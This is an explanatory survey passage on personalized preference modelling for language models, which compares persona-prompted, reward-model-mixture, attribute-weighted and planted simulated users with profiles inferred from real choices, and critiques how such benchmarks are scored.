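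It seems better to separate what people prefer from which preferences a system should serve. Researchers can record that Colin prefers A, and a developer can still exclude some kinds of preference under a published rule that others can criticize. The main objection is that someone could use a record of preferences for dangerous responses to train a dangerous model. For such preferences, it may be enough to state which categories the dataset leaves out. People will still dispute which preferences to exclude, since participants in Li and colleagues' study disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the harm scale.

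Researchers can learn about lawful tastes by asking the people who have them. Li and colleagues obtained ethics approval and consent, paid participants $15 an hour and released the ratings anonymously. GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately from their other ratings than from a written summary of the values behind those ratings, with average errors of 0.196 and 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1.

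Rare tastes are expensive to study, though, because researchers have to screen about 2,000 people to find 100 who share a taste held by one in 20. The responses people compare also need to be varied, as Community Alignment aimed for, since a choice between two clean toasts can't reveal a taste for crude ones. Li and colleagues also warn that findings like theirs could be misused to profile or stereotype people, a greater risk for those with unpopular tastes.

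## Are mixtures of reward models better simulated users than written personas?

When a generator plays a user from a written persona, it makes every choice, so its default preferences and safety training can affect every user's labels. Some researchers avoid this by giving each simulated user a numerical rule for scoring responses instead of a job, age or life story. The user prefers whichever response scores higher. These users are very easy to create, and in the one direct comparison they disagreed with one another much more than persona-prompted users did. But their preferences don't belong to any person, real or described, so they are more useful for testing personalization methods than for predicting what people want.

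### How PersonalLLM builds a user

*PersonalLLM* is a public benchmark for methods that adapt to individuals, and the source of the weighted users in *PAFO*. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) had eight strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, each answer 10,402 open-ended prompts from existing datasets. They wanted all the answers to be good because reward models that rank good answers above bad ones might still rank the good answers differently. Ten published reward models then scored every response.

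User i's score for response y to prompt x is the weighted sum

R_i(x, y) = w_i1 RM_1(x, y) + w_i2 RM_2(x, y) + ... + w_i10 RM_10(x, y)

where RM_b(x, y) is the score from reward model b and w_ib is the weight that user i gives it. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose we could describe Ruth and Deniz this way, with only two reward models. Ruth's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and Deniz's are 0.3 and 0.7.

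| Response | Model 1's score | Model 2's score | Ruth's total | Deniz's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short refusal) | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| B (longer discussion) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.05 |

Ruth picks A and Deniz picks B. Any user who gives Model 1 more than 43% of the weight picks A.

A mixture can also give its highest score to a response that none of its reward models ranks first. Suppose the compromise, response C, scores 1.2 under Model 1 and 0.9 under Model 2. Both models rank C second, but a user who weights them equally ranks it first, with an average score of 1.05, compared with 1.0 for A and 0.75 for B.

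The weights are hard to interpret because reward models may use different scales. If Model 2 multiplied all its scores by ten, it would still rank the responses in the same order, but Ruth's total for B would rise to 3.0 and she would switch to B. The published formula doesn't put the scores on a common scale, so a reward model whose scores vary widely could dominate the total even for users who give it little weight.

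### How different are the users from one another?

Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter, α, controls how evenly a user's weight spreads across the reward models. When α is small, nearly all of the weight falls on one model, and as α grows, every weight approaches 10% and the users become nearly identical.

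With ten reward models, a user's largest weight averages at least (1 + α) / (1 + 10α). This minimum is 55% when α is 0.1, 70% when it is 0.05 (the value in most of Zollo and colleagues' experiments) and 92% when it is 0.01. *PAFO* sets α to 0.001 to make the users' preferences differ more strongly. The largest weight then averages at least 99%, so *PAFO*'s 100 simulated users are close to ten users with about ten copies of each.

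Even the ten reward models probably don't represent ten independent sets of preferences, because three come from the OpenAssistant project and a single account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face published another three.

### The comparison with persona prompting

Zollo and colleagues had 1,000 mixture users choose their favourite of the eight responses to each test prompt. They then did the same with persona-prompted users.

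| | Mixture users | Persona-prompted users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which one response wins a majority | about 50% | close to 90% |
| Prompts on which five or more responses get a vote | about 60% | about 30% |

The persona-prompted users also strongly favoured the responses of four of the eight language models, while the mixture users spread their votes more evenly.

This fits the other evidence of collapse, but the test used a weak form of persona prompting. The researchers prompted one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3, to score responses on behalf of personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of short descriptions. (The number of personas is 1,000 in the conference paper and 500 in Zollo and colleagues' 2024 preprint.) Reward models are trained to score responses, not to play characters, so a short description may barely change their scores. FsfairX-LLaMA3 is also one of the ten models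 in the mixtures, so the test compared one reward model given many descriptions with ten reward models that already disagreed.

We can't tell from this how well a strong language model with a rich profile of each user would do. PRISM-X, by Kirk and colleagues, used a setup closer to that, but GPT-4o judged different responses.

Some of the mixture users' variety may also be noise. One sample prompt in PersonalLLM asks for five words that rhyme with "cat", and all eight responses are short lists of words like "bat" and "hat", but each reward model still scores one of them highest. If ten models each picked one of eight responses at random, they would pick 5.9 different ones on average, so votes spread across five or more responses aren't good evidence that the models' preferences differ.

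Some of the disagreement is systematic, though. The mixture users disagreed more on prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts that began with "who", "when" or "where". They also differed in how much they liked long or heavily formatted responses, as real people do. But Zollo and colleagues had no human votes on these responses, so we don't know whether people's preferences would be closer to those of the mixture users or the persona-prompted ones.

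### What the survey comparison measures

Zollo and colleagues compared mixture users with people on OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions. For each question, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers, which depends on how many answers would have to move along the scale to make the two distributions match, and how far. They subtracted this distance from 1 to get a representativeness score. The mixture users scored 0.839 for the US population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study.

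That is less impressive than it sounds, because the score favors any population with varied answers. Suppose people's answers to a four-option question split 20/40/25/15. Simulated users who answered at random would score 0.92, while simulated users who all gave the most popular answer would score only 0.75 (with the two ends of the scale set 1 apart). The older language models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored around 0.7 for most demographic groups, while its much smaller and weaker model ada scored around 0.8.

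The mixture users also beat the language models for 59 of 60 demographic groups, but they didn't simulate any of those groups. Zollo and colleagues compared the same simulated population with each group, and it scored 0.812 for Republicans and 0.834 for Democrats.

As with the simulated votes in PRISM-X, a good match for a population doesn't show that the individual simulated users are accurate. Each copy in PRISM-X could be checked against a real person's choices, but mixture users don't correspond to real people, so their individual choices can't be checked this way.

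### What no mixture can prefer

If every reward model scores A above B, every mixture user prefers A. The difference between a user's two totals is

R_i(x, A) - R_i(x, B) = the sum over b of w_ib × (RM_b(x, A) - RM_b(x, B))

If every gap in the brackets is positive and no weight is negative, the sum must be positive, regardless of α or how many users are generated.

Colin's taste for crude jokes could easily disappear this way. Developers often train reward models on data about what is helpful and harmless, so all ten might score the clean toast higher. Then none of the simulated users would prefer the crude one, however many we generated.

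One of Zollo and colleagues' experiments suggests that the ten reward models share a preference for responses from stronger language models. They had Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot, answer new prompts after seeing examples of responses that a simulated user had liked. The user scored these answers higher than answers written without examples. But scores also rose when the examples were the responses the user had liked least, falsely labelled as liked. The researchers think this is probably because all the examples came from models stronger than Llama 3 8B. A method can therefore raise these users' scores without learning anything about them.

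Allowing negative weights removes the restriction. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on synthetic users with opposed tastes. With a single shared component, their method, which allows negative weights, got 89% of held-out pairs right, while LoRe, which allows only non-negative weights, got 51%. LoRe reached 89% with two components, because a positive weight on a mirror-image component has the same effect as a negative weight on the original.

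Negative weights make sense for qualities that reasonable people dislike, such as heavy formatting. They make less sense for a general-purpose reward model, since a user who weights one negatively would tend to prefer worse answers.

### Users defined by what they value

Another approach simulates users with ratings of named attributes instead of reward models. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built UltraFeedback-P from a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Each simulated user prefers the response with the higher rating on a single attribute. One version of UltraFeedback-P has two types of user, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and the other has four types, one for each attribute.

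Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the users agreed. With two types of user, this leaves only pairs to which the two types give opposite labels, so a reward model that ignores the user can't get more than 50% right. Their method, which infers a user's preferences from a few labelled pairs, got about 75% right.

This filter makes it easy to see whether a method personalizes, but it also exaggerates how much personalization matters. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two types of user that includes pairs that both types agree on.

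| Reward model | Pairs on which the types agree | Pairs on which they disagree | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user | 74.5% | 49.9% | 61.8% |
| Knows each user's type | | | 64.5% |

Knowing the user's type now raises accuracy by less than three points, compared with about 25 points for Poddar and colleagues' method on the filtered data. The two studies also used different language models and methods, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

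Overall accuracy can hide a failure to personalize. In a simpler test by Poddar and colleagues, two simulated users ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about the middle two. A reward model that ignored the user got 95% of all pairs right, but only 63% of the pairs the users disagreed on.

Choi and colleagues' dataset has 10,000 simulated users but only two or four different tastes, depending on the version. In the version with two, each user has exactly the same taste as 4,999 others. Their method learns about a user from people who made similar choices, so this gives it a large advantage that it wouldn't have with real people. Some of the simulated users also judge everything by honesty alone, which real people don't do.

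### Users with planted preferences

The labels in Eldagla and colleagues' synthetic dataset come from a formula. User u's score for response y is

U_u(y) = the sum over k of ω_uk × z_k(y)

where z_k(y) measures how strongly the response shows quality k, one of ten, and ω_uk is the user's weight on it, which can be negative.

To measure a quality, the researchers first have a language model write pairs of responses that differ mainly in that quality. A reward model turns each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. The difference between the two embeddings in a pair, averaged over all pairs, gives a direction in embedding space, and z_k(y) is the position of response y along it. They standardize these positions to avoid mismatched scales. They also discard pairs where a user has almost no preference, and users who are too similar to others.

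The preferences are called planted because the researchers put them there and know exactly what they are. A user's true weights predict 100% of the labels correctly, so a method that gets 91% right falls nine points short. With real people, we couldn't tell how much of a shortfall came from the method and how much from people contradicting themselves.

The named qualities overlap, and their directions depend partly on which model wrote the examples. In Eldagla and colleagues' first list, the directions for safety and values were nearly the same, and five measures of general quality overlapped so much that the researchers kept only one. They also measured six qualities twice, using examples that different language models wrote from identical prompts. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.67, where 1 means the same direction and -1 the opposite one. For repetition,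 it was -0.25, so a user who dislikes repetition when it is measured with one model's examples might slightly like it when it is measured with the other's.

Planted preferences can also be unrealistically easy to learn. Eldagla and colleagues fitted their models to the same kind of embeddings they had used to define the preferences, and the true rule was a weighted sum, which is the form their method fits. A real preference might depend on the topic, the user's mood or a combination of qualities.

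### Success with planted users may not carry over to people

Eldagla and colleagues tested the same method on planted users and on real choices from PRISM and Community Alignment. The method splits each user's reward into a shared part and a personal part. To see whether the personal part was useful, they predicted each user's choices using the reward fitted to that user, then the one fitted to someone else.

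For the planted users, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, but for the real people in both datasets the difference was about zero. In Community Alignment, removing the personal part of the reward changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and the personal part didn't improve accuracy even for people with at least 250 labelled pairs.

Lack of data doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM embeddings, with half the users for it and half against, the method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can find strong, simple differences between users with as much data as PRISM provides. It may still have missed real differences that were weaker or took another form.

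Dong and colleagues found another difference between synthetic and human data. They trained a reward model that already did well on tests of safety and reasoning on individual users' labels. Its performance on those tests fell substantially after training on PersonalLLM's synthetic users, but stayed about the same after training on real people's judgements of Reddit summaries. The tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the drop to the synthetic users alone.

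Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to improve image recognition. They say that telling 120 dog breeds apart isn't a realistic task, but that progress on ImageNet still led to progress in real applications. However, ImageNet's photographs showed real dogs, while no one holds the preferences in PersonalLLM. Researchers have to test whether progress on PersonalLLM carries over to real users, and Eldagla and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that it does.

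### Which kind of simulated user is better?

| | Written personas | Mixtures of reward models | Attribute weights | Planted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | often too little | more, but limited by the base models and partly noise | a few fixed tastes | as much as the researchers choose |
| Realism | mixed, but testable against real people | no real counterparts | no real counterparts | no real counterparts |
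| Known true preferences | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Interpretability | easy to read, but the reasons for a choice are unclear | exact weights on unnamed tastes | clear | named qualities, with some doubt about what they measure |
| Cost of adding a user | new model calls for every label | almost nothing | almost nothing | almost nothing |

Simulating many users takes much less computation with mixtures of reward models than with written personas. If 1,000 personas each choose a favourite response to 1,000 prompts, a language model has to make a million choices. In PersonalLLM, ten reward models score eight responses to each of the 1,000 test prompts, and these 80,000 scores are enough for any number of users. Evaluating a new response takes only ten more scores, however many users there are.

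Unlike prompted models, numerical users are also perfectly consistent, which makes them good for finding bugs and comparing methods. For example, Dong and colleagues knew exactly what the minority user in PersonalLLM preferred, so they could see that a pooled model matched those preferences poorly, while a reward model trained only on that user's labels matched them well.

But numerical users can't replace written personas for studying how a description of someone relates to what they want. We can't use a mixture user to predict whether a night-shift nurse would want a shorter answer, and it can't explain a choice or hold a conversation. Zollo and colleagues see the lack of a description as an advantage, because they consider it reductive to predict people's preferences from race or gender. Their method doesn't use such labels, although the reward models may have biases of their own.

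Personas have this advantage only if researchers check them against real people. Zhang and colleagues warn that relying on simulated users of any kind may bias personalization benchmarks or make systems look more capable than they are. If a persona is unchecked, nobody knows whether a real person shares its preferences, which is much the same problem that mixtures have. Its labels are also less consistent than a mixture's and cost more.

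## Can a useful profile be inferred from a few real choices?

Researchers can infer a profile from choices a real person made. Written personas don't include such choices, and mixtures of reward models produce only simulated ones. The profile is useful if it helps predict what the same person chooses next. Researchers can easily test this against the person's own labels, but they often have only 5 to 15 preference pairs per person to infer the profile from.

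### One choice fits many explanations

Ruth picked the two-sentence refusal over the longer discussion. She may like short answers, want wording she can send immediately, dislike being asked questions, or think her sister shouldn't get the money. All four explanations fit, but they predict different choices between a short "yes" and a long "no". In a smaller example from *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" may want vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity.

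Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. More choices help only if they distinguish between the possible explanations. If the shorter response is always the one that refuses, even a hundred choices can't show whether Ruth cares about length or about refusing.

People's inconsistency makes this harder. If Ruth picks the response that suits her 88% of the time, the true explanation of her preferences has only a 53% chance of fitting all five of her choices. A useless explanation that is right half the time by luck has a 1 in 32 chance of fitting all five. A language model that generates dozens of explanations will therefore probably find one that fits all five but predicts her other choices no better than chance.

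### Explaining anonymous choices

Balepur and colleagues had language models explain single choices from ordinary preference datasets. For each pair of responses, a model wrote a one-sentence persona of someone who would prefer the chosen response and another of someone who would prefer the rejected one. In a dataset of advice questions, "meticulous" was typical of the personas for chosen responses, and "to-the-point" was typical of those for rejected ones. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data would learn to score the detailed answer higher regardless of the user.

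As a check, GPT-4o read each persona and picked the response that such a person would prefer. It picked the intended response for 91% of the personas written by Llama 3.1 405B. Three PhD students rated 80 personas. They found the personas for both chosen and rejected responses plausible, but expected those for rejected responses to describe fewer people.

These checks show that the personas are plausible explanations, but not that they are correct. For the pizza answer, "wants vegetarian food" and "likes brevity" would both pass. Since the data don't identify the person who chose, nobody can test the persona on that person's next choice. Balepur and colleagues also note that several choices might reveal patterns that a single choice can't, such as wanting short answers about news and long ones about food.

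A chatbot can still learn to follow a profile from the personas. Balepur and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give the chosen response when it received the matching persona. Eight students then wrote 144 new personas and rated the answers given for them. On questions from one dataset, the model's answers were clearly better personalized than those of a model trained without personas, and answered the questions about as well. On a second dataset, the gain was small.

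### How SynthesizeMe builds a profile

Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, uses several choices by the same person and sets some of them aside for validation. It has three steps:

1. A language model sees a request and two responses, suggests which one the user might prefer and why, and predicts the choice. It has no other information about the user. SynthesizeMe discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It does this ten times with random subsets of the person's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the validation choices.
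2. The model turns the surviving explanations, and the choices they explain, into a written persona. Ryan and colleagues had used an automatic optimizer to improve the instructions for this step, based on other PRISM users.
3. With the persona in its prompt, the model explains the person's choices again in ten more trials. SynthesizeMe keeps the past choices that work best as examples for predicting the validation choices.

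A judge conditioned on the persona and the examples then predicts a new choice. FSPO, which Ryan and colleagues describe as concurrent work, also generates a persona as one of its steps.

Checking explanations against validation choices is a sensible guard against lucky fits, but a weak one with so little data. According to counts in *EpiPersona*, which uses the same split of the data, the 89 Chatbot Arena users in the test set have 514 past choices in total, an average of just under six each. If two of the six are used for validation, a set of explanations no better than a coin flip would predict both correctly a quarter of the time, and at least one of ten such independent sets would do so 94% of the time. PRISM users have about 15 past choices each, but these come from only a handful of conversations.

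### Past choices helped more than the persona

Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on PersonalRewardBench, their filtered set of Chatbot Arena and PRISM users. The filter relies partly on disagreement among five model judges. This doesn't guarantee that people would disagree, because the judges can also disagree when two responses are difficult to compare or nearly equal.

The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B predicted the person's choice with different kinds of information.

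| Information about the person | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Notes collected from past conversations | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| SynthesizeMe persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 4 points either way for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. The persona alone gave no detectable benefit, and adding it to the examples didn't help either. Nearly all the gain came from showing the judge some of the person's actual choices.

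Personas helped a smaller model more. On Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 53.7% with no information to 57.4% with its own personas. It reached 59.2% with persona-writing instructions that the researchers had optimized using the 70B model, and adding examples raised this to 61.6%.

Part of the benefit from examples may not be personal. A few real choices also show a judge what Chatbot Arena users tend to like, so another user's choices might have helped too. Ryan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include another user's choices as a control. A study of annotators by He and colleagues did, and found that only part of the gain from examples was personal.

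The personas were fairly generic. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each PRISM persona strongly matched its owner's statement of what they wanted from an AI. For personas from the 70B model, it found a match 56.1% of the time, compared with 46–47% when the statement came from a random participant. The most common themes among the Chatbot Arena personas were analytical depth, structured information and curiosity, which could describe many people who try chatbots.

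On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each extra past choice per person, up to the 15 that the researchers tested. SynthesizeMe also improved 12 of 14 results in a test with seven other models, but on Chatbot Arena it lowered the accuracy of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 68.1% to 66.4%.

### The unpersonalized model that beat the profiles

Ryan and colleagues also trained a plain Bradley-Terry reward model on the human choices in the two datasets. It had no information about who was choosing, yet it beat every judge in the table above. It also beat three personalized reward models that represent people with numbers instead of text:

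- Variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, compresses a person's labelled pairs into a vector that the reward model uses as an extra input.
- PAL describes each person as a weighted mixture of a few typical sets of preferences.
- Group preference optimization (GPO) trains a separate network to predict new preferences from numerical representations of earlier ones.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
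|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 56.7% | 58.1% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 54.9% | | 58.2% | |
| PAL | 56.7% | | 54.2% | |
| Unpersonalized | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Unpersonalized model, plus SynthesizeMe personas | 67.3% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Unpersonalized model, plus personas and examples | 69.7% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

Adding personas changed accuracy by at most about one point in these four columns, well within the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for prompted judges, and suggest first tuning a reward model on general data if there is enough of it.

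The unpersonalized model scored 71.5% while ignoring the user, so shared taste must decide many of the benchmark's pairs, even though Ryan and colleagues had filtered them to keep those that depend on personal taste.

The comparison with GPO, VPL and PAL isn't entirely fair, because the unpersonalized model was trained on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 training entries from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. The filtered benchmark has only 23 Chatbot Arena users for training. *EpiPersona*'s own unpersonalized Bradley-Terry model scored 54.1% on the same Chatbot Arena benchmark at the 8B size, 14 points below Ryan and colleagues' version. *EpiPersona* lists only 305 Chatbot Arena pairs in its training split, which probably explains most of the gap. A personalized method can therefore look good next to an unpersonalized model trained on too little data to learn what most people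 like.

### Training the summary writer on its predictions

SynthesizeMe's personas may have added little because the model that wrote them wasn't trained to select details that help predict a choice. One remedy is to reward the model for writing profiles that improve predictions. In *RLPF* (2024), a language model summarized records of a user's past activities, and a second model used the summary to predict the next activity. Training updated only the first model, rewarding it when the prediction was correct.

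Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, train both models together. In their method, PLUS, a summary writer reads a person's past conversations and writes a summary z. A reward model then scores two responses with z as an extra input. If the person chose a over b, the summary earns

log(1 / (1 + exp(-(r(a | z) - r(b | z)))))

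This is the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the person's actual choice. The closer it is to zero, the better the summary.

Suppose one summary of Ruth is "often asks about family and money" and another is "wants short answers she can use at once". With the first, the reward model scores the short refusal 0.1 higher than the discussion, so her choice has a probability of 52% and the summary gets a reward of -0.64. With the second, the gap is 2, the probability is 88% and the reward is -0.13. Reinforcement learning makes summaries like the second more likely. The reward model then trains on the new summaries, and the two steps repeat.

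Nam and colleagues found that summaries from models not trained for the task, even GPT-4, often left out details needed to predict preferences. They argue that such summaries tend to describe what someone talked about instead of the style of conversation they like. When the topic changed, the reward model did worse with the full history than with a summary from a trained model.

PLUS was 11–77% more accurate than an unpersonalized reward model on Pets and UltraFeedback-P, but both datasets favor personalization. In Pets, half the simulated users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats. For UltraFeedback-P, Nam and colleagues used the same filter as Poddar and colleagues, which removes every pair the users agree on. Real people's tastes overlap much more, so these gains are little evidence of how well PLUS would do against a well-trained pooled model on real choices.

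Nam and colleagues also trained PLUS on 1,000 PRISM participants and gave its summaries to GPT-4o. Responses written with a summary beat GPT-4o's default responses 72% of the time. This eases the worry that training the two models together could produce summaries that only their own reward model can use, since GPT-4o had no part in the training. But some of the improvement could come from advice that would improve a response for almost anyone, such as asking for more detail.

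### Vectors or text?

A profile stored as a vector can hold patterns that are hard to put into words, and a reward model can learn to use it directly. The per-person model in PRISM-X worked this way. A text profile is easier to inspect and to move between systems.

Neither VPL nor SynthesizeMe is consistently more accurate. In Ryan and colleagues' tests with 8B models, VPL beat the best SynthesizeMe judge on PRISM (58.2% to 55.2%), but SynthesizeMe beat every vector method on Chatbot Arena by about five percentage points. VPL had been trained on preference data, while the SynthesizeMe judge was an ordinary chatbot with a longer prompt.

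*EpiPersona* combines the two. It encodes each of a person's past choices as a vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors shared by all users (256 entries for PRISM). Two people who both like directness can therefore share an entry, even if one was asking about work and the other about shopping. One version of EpiPersona uses the entries to score responses, while the other uses them to write a description of what the person probably wants from the current conversation, which a separate judge then reads.

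On PRISM, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, these descriptions gave 59.4% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the best text-only profiles and 56.3% with no profile. On Chatbot Arena, several text-only profiles did worse than no profile. EpiPersona's main advantage was with unfamiliar topics. When the new conversation was unlike the person's earlier ones, its accuracy fell by about 4 points, compared with 14 to 18 for SynthesizeMe and for Balepur and colleagues' method. A written persona may include too much about the topics the person happened to discuss.

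Ruth could read a text profile and delete a wrong line, but she couldn't do this with a list of numbers. With EpiPersona, she could read the descriptions but not the codebook entries behind them. A readable profile can still be inaccurate, as with the SynthesizeMe personas that fitted a random person nearly as well as the person they described.

The clearest advantage of text over a vector is that text can transfer between models, whereas a model can use a vector only if it was trained to. SynthesizeMe prompts built with Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, still improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, trained an 8B model called AlignXplore+ to write summaries that any other model could use. The training rewards a summary for making the person's real choice more probable, as in PLUS, and also for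 being a good starting point for later updates.

AlignXplore+ was compared with TALLRec, a version of the same base model tuned to predict choices directly from the raw history. An untuned model read the AlignXplore+ summaries and predicted the choices from them.

| What the model predicts | TALLRec, from raw history | AlignXplore+, from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| News clicks (MIND) | 82.0% | 71.4% |
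| Books (Amazon) | 94.9% | 86.4% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 97.9% | 75.8% |
| Responses (PersonaMem) | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| Responses (AlignX) | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Responses (P-SOUPS, average of three tests) | 60.7% | 82.3% |

The summaries did worse on all three recommendation tasks and had their largest advantage on P-SOUPS. That dataset's simulated users have a few fixed preferences that one sentence can describe almost completely, while a real person's taste in films is harder to sum up.

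The main results don't include a model tuned on the same data but without user history. Such a model might do well on the recommendation tasks just by learning which books and films are popular, so we can't tell how much the scores in either column depend on knowing the person.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a summary of a person's choices in one activity helps predict their choices in another. Summaries of choices between responses predicted news choices with 74.9% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for summaries by an untrained model. Summaries of news clicks predicted choices between responses with only 51.1% accuracy, barely better than chance. The researchers had to combine existing datasets for these tests, so the results may not reflect how well a summary would transfer between services that a real person uses.

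When Liu and colleagues removed the rejected options from the histories and left only what people had chosen, accuracy on AlignX fell from 75.0% to 63.8%. A log of responses that someone liked is therefore a much poorer basis for a profile than a record that also includes the options they rejected.

### Can a profile beat a well-tuned pooled model?

*Personalized RewardBench*, a different benchmark from Ryan and colleagues' similarly named one, provides mixed evidence. Its profiles contain up to ten of a person's past questions rather than their past choices. Gemini 3 Flash got 72–76% of the pairs right with no profile, because many of the users' criteria overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone. Pasting the past questions into the prompt made general reward models perform worse.

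The researchers also trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena choices, with and without text about the user. The table shows their average accuracy across the benchmark's three subject areas.

| Reward model | 3B, no profile | 3B, with profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
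| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The small Bradley-Terry model without a profile had the best result. At the larger size, most methods did better with a profile, but the Bradley-Terry model was a weak baseline there because it scored 11 points worse than its smaller version. The no-profile results may also be an imperfect control, since according to one passage in the paper, the Bradley-Terry model received some user context even without the added persona.

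Gemini 3 Flash reached 98–99% accuracy when it received the user's actual criteria. The score is high partly because a model wrote the benchmark's responses to meet or avoid those criteria, but it still shows that judges can apply a good description once they have one, and that the hard part is inferring it. Pasting in the user's past questions lowered accuracy. A model trained to predict the criteria from those questions recovered the loss, and often did better than using no profile.

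The best evidence for inferred profiles comes from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its reward model reads a person's past choices, writes a persona suited to the current request, turns it into a weighted list of criteria, and scores each response against the list. The researchers first trained the model on examples written by OpenAI's o3, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for predicting the right choice and for reasoning that covered the person's stated preferences. On PersonalRewardBench, it beat an unpersonalized reward model tuned on the unfiltered data.

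| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |

The leads range from 2.1 to 5.5 points. They are more certain on PRISM, where the standard errors are below one point, than on Chatbot Arena, where the standard errors are about two points.

Some of the lead may come from P-GenRM's written reasoning or from o3's examples instead of the profile. The main comparisons can't separate these because they don't include a model with the same training but no access to past choices. One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments comes close, with the 8B model scoring responses using only the preferences of eight similar users. Its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. Both lower scores are below those of the unpersonalized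 model, so P-GenRM does use the person's own history.

Scores based on similar users added little even when combined with scores based on the person's own history. Averaging 16 scores based on the person's own history with 8 based on similar users gave 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. Averaging 32 scores based on the person's own history gave 75.6% and 67.7%. Most of the improvement over a single score therefore seems to come from averaging out noise, which might also help a judge with no profile.

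Zhang and colleagues also compared inferred profiles with what people say about themselves. On a sample of PRISM data, o3 predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the person and 63.3% with demographics. It predicted 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices and 64.2% with the person's own instructions for how an AI should behave. With both of these and the person's ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity, it predicted 66.2%, so past choices and stated wishes seem to contain partly different information.

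## What does a score mean when simulated users both train and grade a model?

Nobody can check an invented persona against a real person's next choice, so researchers often grade their models with more labels from simulated users. The work then forms a loop:

1. A generator writes the personas, the responses and the preference labels.
2. A model learns from those labels.
3. The same generator, or a similar one, plays the personas again and grades the model.

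*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) uses one model for the first two steps. The model writes requests for many personas, answers them, ranks its own answers and trains on the rankings.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) defines one possible problem, in which a judge scores a model too high because the judge is related to the language model that generated the training data. "Too high" here means higher than an unrelated judge of similar ability would score it. Switching to an unrelated judge doesn't fully solve the problem for personalization, since that judge can also be wrong about what Ruth wants.

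### What a high score can hide

Suppose the generator's labels match real people's choices on 70% of pairs, and the trained model matches the generator on 95%. If the generator does the grading, the model's score is 95%. With two responses to choose from, the model can match a person either by copying a correct label or by departing from a wrong one. If its departures have nothing to do with the generator's errors, its agreement with people is

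0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68

The 68% depends on that independence. Agreement would be 65% if every departure fell on a correct label, and 75% if every one fell on a wrong label. The higher figure is possible because some of a generator's errors are random, such as those from position bias when responses are shown in random order, and a model trained on many labels can average them out. But it can't average out a stereotype about nurses, which pushes the labels the same way every time.

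A model that had learned from real people would do badly in this test.

| Model | Score from the generator | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's labels | 95% | 68% |
| Trained on real choices | 62% | 80% |
| Perfect knowledge of what people choose | 70% | 100% |

(The middle row again assumes unrelated errors.) The simulated test puts the three models in nearly the reverse of the right order.

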